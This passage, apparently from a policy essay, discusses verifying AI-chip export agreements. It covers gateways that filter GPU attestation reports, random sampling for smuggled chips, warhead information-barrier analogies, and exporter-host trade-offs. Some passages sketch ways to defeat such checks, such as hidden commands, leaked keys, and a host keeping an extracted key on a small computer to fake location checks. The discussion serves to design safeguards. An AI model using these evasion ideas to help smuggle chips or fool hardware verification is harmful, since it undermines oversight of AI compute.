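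NVIDIA's current reports are longer and include values set by the chip. The host can't trim them, because removing anything would invalidate the signature, so a short format needs the exporter's agreement, although the gateway itself needs only ordinary equipment. The host can block the separate stream of temperature and power readings, but a cloud company required to run Fleet Intelligence might then breach NVIDIA's terms.

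The host could also ask for fewer reports. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, and each day the verifier picks 100 at random to report. If smugglers have removed 300 of the GPUs, the chance that a day's sample includes none of them is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%, and after two days it is about 0.2%. The exporter would still find out quickly, and the signatures could carry only a hundredth as much hidden data as if every chip reported daily.

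Incoming messages need filtering too. The verifier's random number could be a secret command for the chip to shut down or start leaking. The gateway can prevent this by hashing that number with a random number of its own and giving the chip only the result, so that the verifier can't choose what the chip receives. The gateway then sends its own number to the verifier with the report, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation and confirm that the report is fresh. This doesn't require any change to the chip's firmware.

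Location checks are harder to filter because they depend on a fast reply. Any delay at the gateway would make the chip look farther away. The host would have to either check these messages within a fraction of a millisecond or let the verifier put its timing server close to the data centre.

A gateway works best for a government that runs its own models in its own building. Customers of a commercial cloud send large amounts of encrypted data in and out all day, and the operator can't restrict them to a fixed format. A spy could rent a GPU in the same data centre as the target, have the rigged hardware pass the stolen data to it, and download the data like any other customer.

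Equipment outside the chip can detect some of what a gateway misses. The host can record which addresses each server contacts and how much data it sends, and can meter power to see whether GPUs are working when no job is assigned. The transfer of a whole model would stand out on a quiet network, but these checks would not reveal a leaked 32-byte key or a kill switch set to trigger on a future date.

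### Machines that both sides can trust

Arms-control researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. A nuclear warhead gives off a pattern of radiation that an inspector could use to confirm it is genuine. The same pattern would reveal design secrets, so the host country can't let the inspector see it. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, checks the pattern internally and shows only a green or a red light.

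Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, describe two versions of warhead inspection. One confirms agreed attributes, such as a plutonium mass above a set threshold, and closely resembles property-based attestation. The other compares the warhead with a reference warhead of the same type. In both, the host has to believe that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to believe that the green light is genuine. Kütt and Glaser call winning the trust of both at once the "fundamental unresolved challenge".

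Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers. In tests with Apple IIe hardware, they could detect subtle differences between radiation patterns in two to three minutes. Glaser (2018) reports in *Hardware Security at the Limit* that sensitive data went onto punched cards, so none of it stayed in a memory that somebody might read later.

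Nobody designing the 6502 processor in the 1970s could have expected it to be used on warheads, so nobody had a reason to build in a backdoor for that purpose. It also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for both sides to trace every one under a microscope. The original design's age doesn't rule out later tampering or counterfeits, so both sides would have to pick their chips at random from old stock and open some of them.

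Training an AI model requires modern accelerators, all of which were made when governments had strong reasons to interfere with them. But a gateway that checks reports needs far less computing power, so it could use an older chip. A 1970s processor could check a signature, and although it would be slow, the delay would be acceptable for a daily report. A somewhat newer chip would be more practical, if it were still simple enough to inspect and made before anyone proposed AI attestation.

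Several groups have suggested building new verification hardware that rival states could both trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes pairing each accelerator with a processor that monitors its use, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The hardware would be open-source and auditable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. Separate devices suit a host better because the exporter's GPU would not have to monitor itself, and the two sides could build and examine the monitor together.

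These are research proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that many of the technologies it relies on have yet to be built or stress-tested. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop of specialists from several fields, and they present their work as a set of open questions about how to implement such mechanisms.

The arms control record is another reason for doubt. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier, although the device only has to check one thing about one object. An AI monitor would have to keep up with hardware that changes every year or two. But AI chips are commercial products that engineers can buy and take apart, which nobody can do with another country's warheads.

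### What the exporter would have to give up

Every check that protects the host takes some control away from the exporter, which wants reports because some data centres hide smuggled or missing chips. Glaser told Princeton University (2019) about a similar danger in warhead inspections, where a country that owns the weapon, builds the measuring machine and controls the room can produce a passing result whenever it likes.

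A gateway gives the host less power than that. The host can't forge a report without the chip's private key. It can at most block or delay one, and the exporter can treat a missing report as a failed check. If the host instead replaced 10,000 signed reports with its own statement that all the chips passed, that would remove nearly all the hidden data, but the exporter would again have to rely on the host's word.

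Opening chips is more dangerous to the exporter. An engineer who can photograph a root of trust in detail may also learn how to extract its key. A dishonest host could then sell the GPU to a smuggler and leave its key in the approved data centre, on a small computer that would keep answering location checks. NVIDIA could cancel the certificates of the chips that the host had officially destroyed, but the host's engineers would still know how to extract the key from every other chip of the same model.
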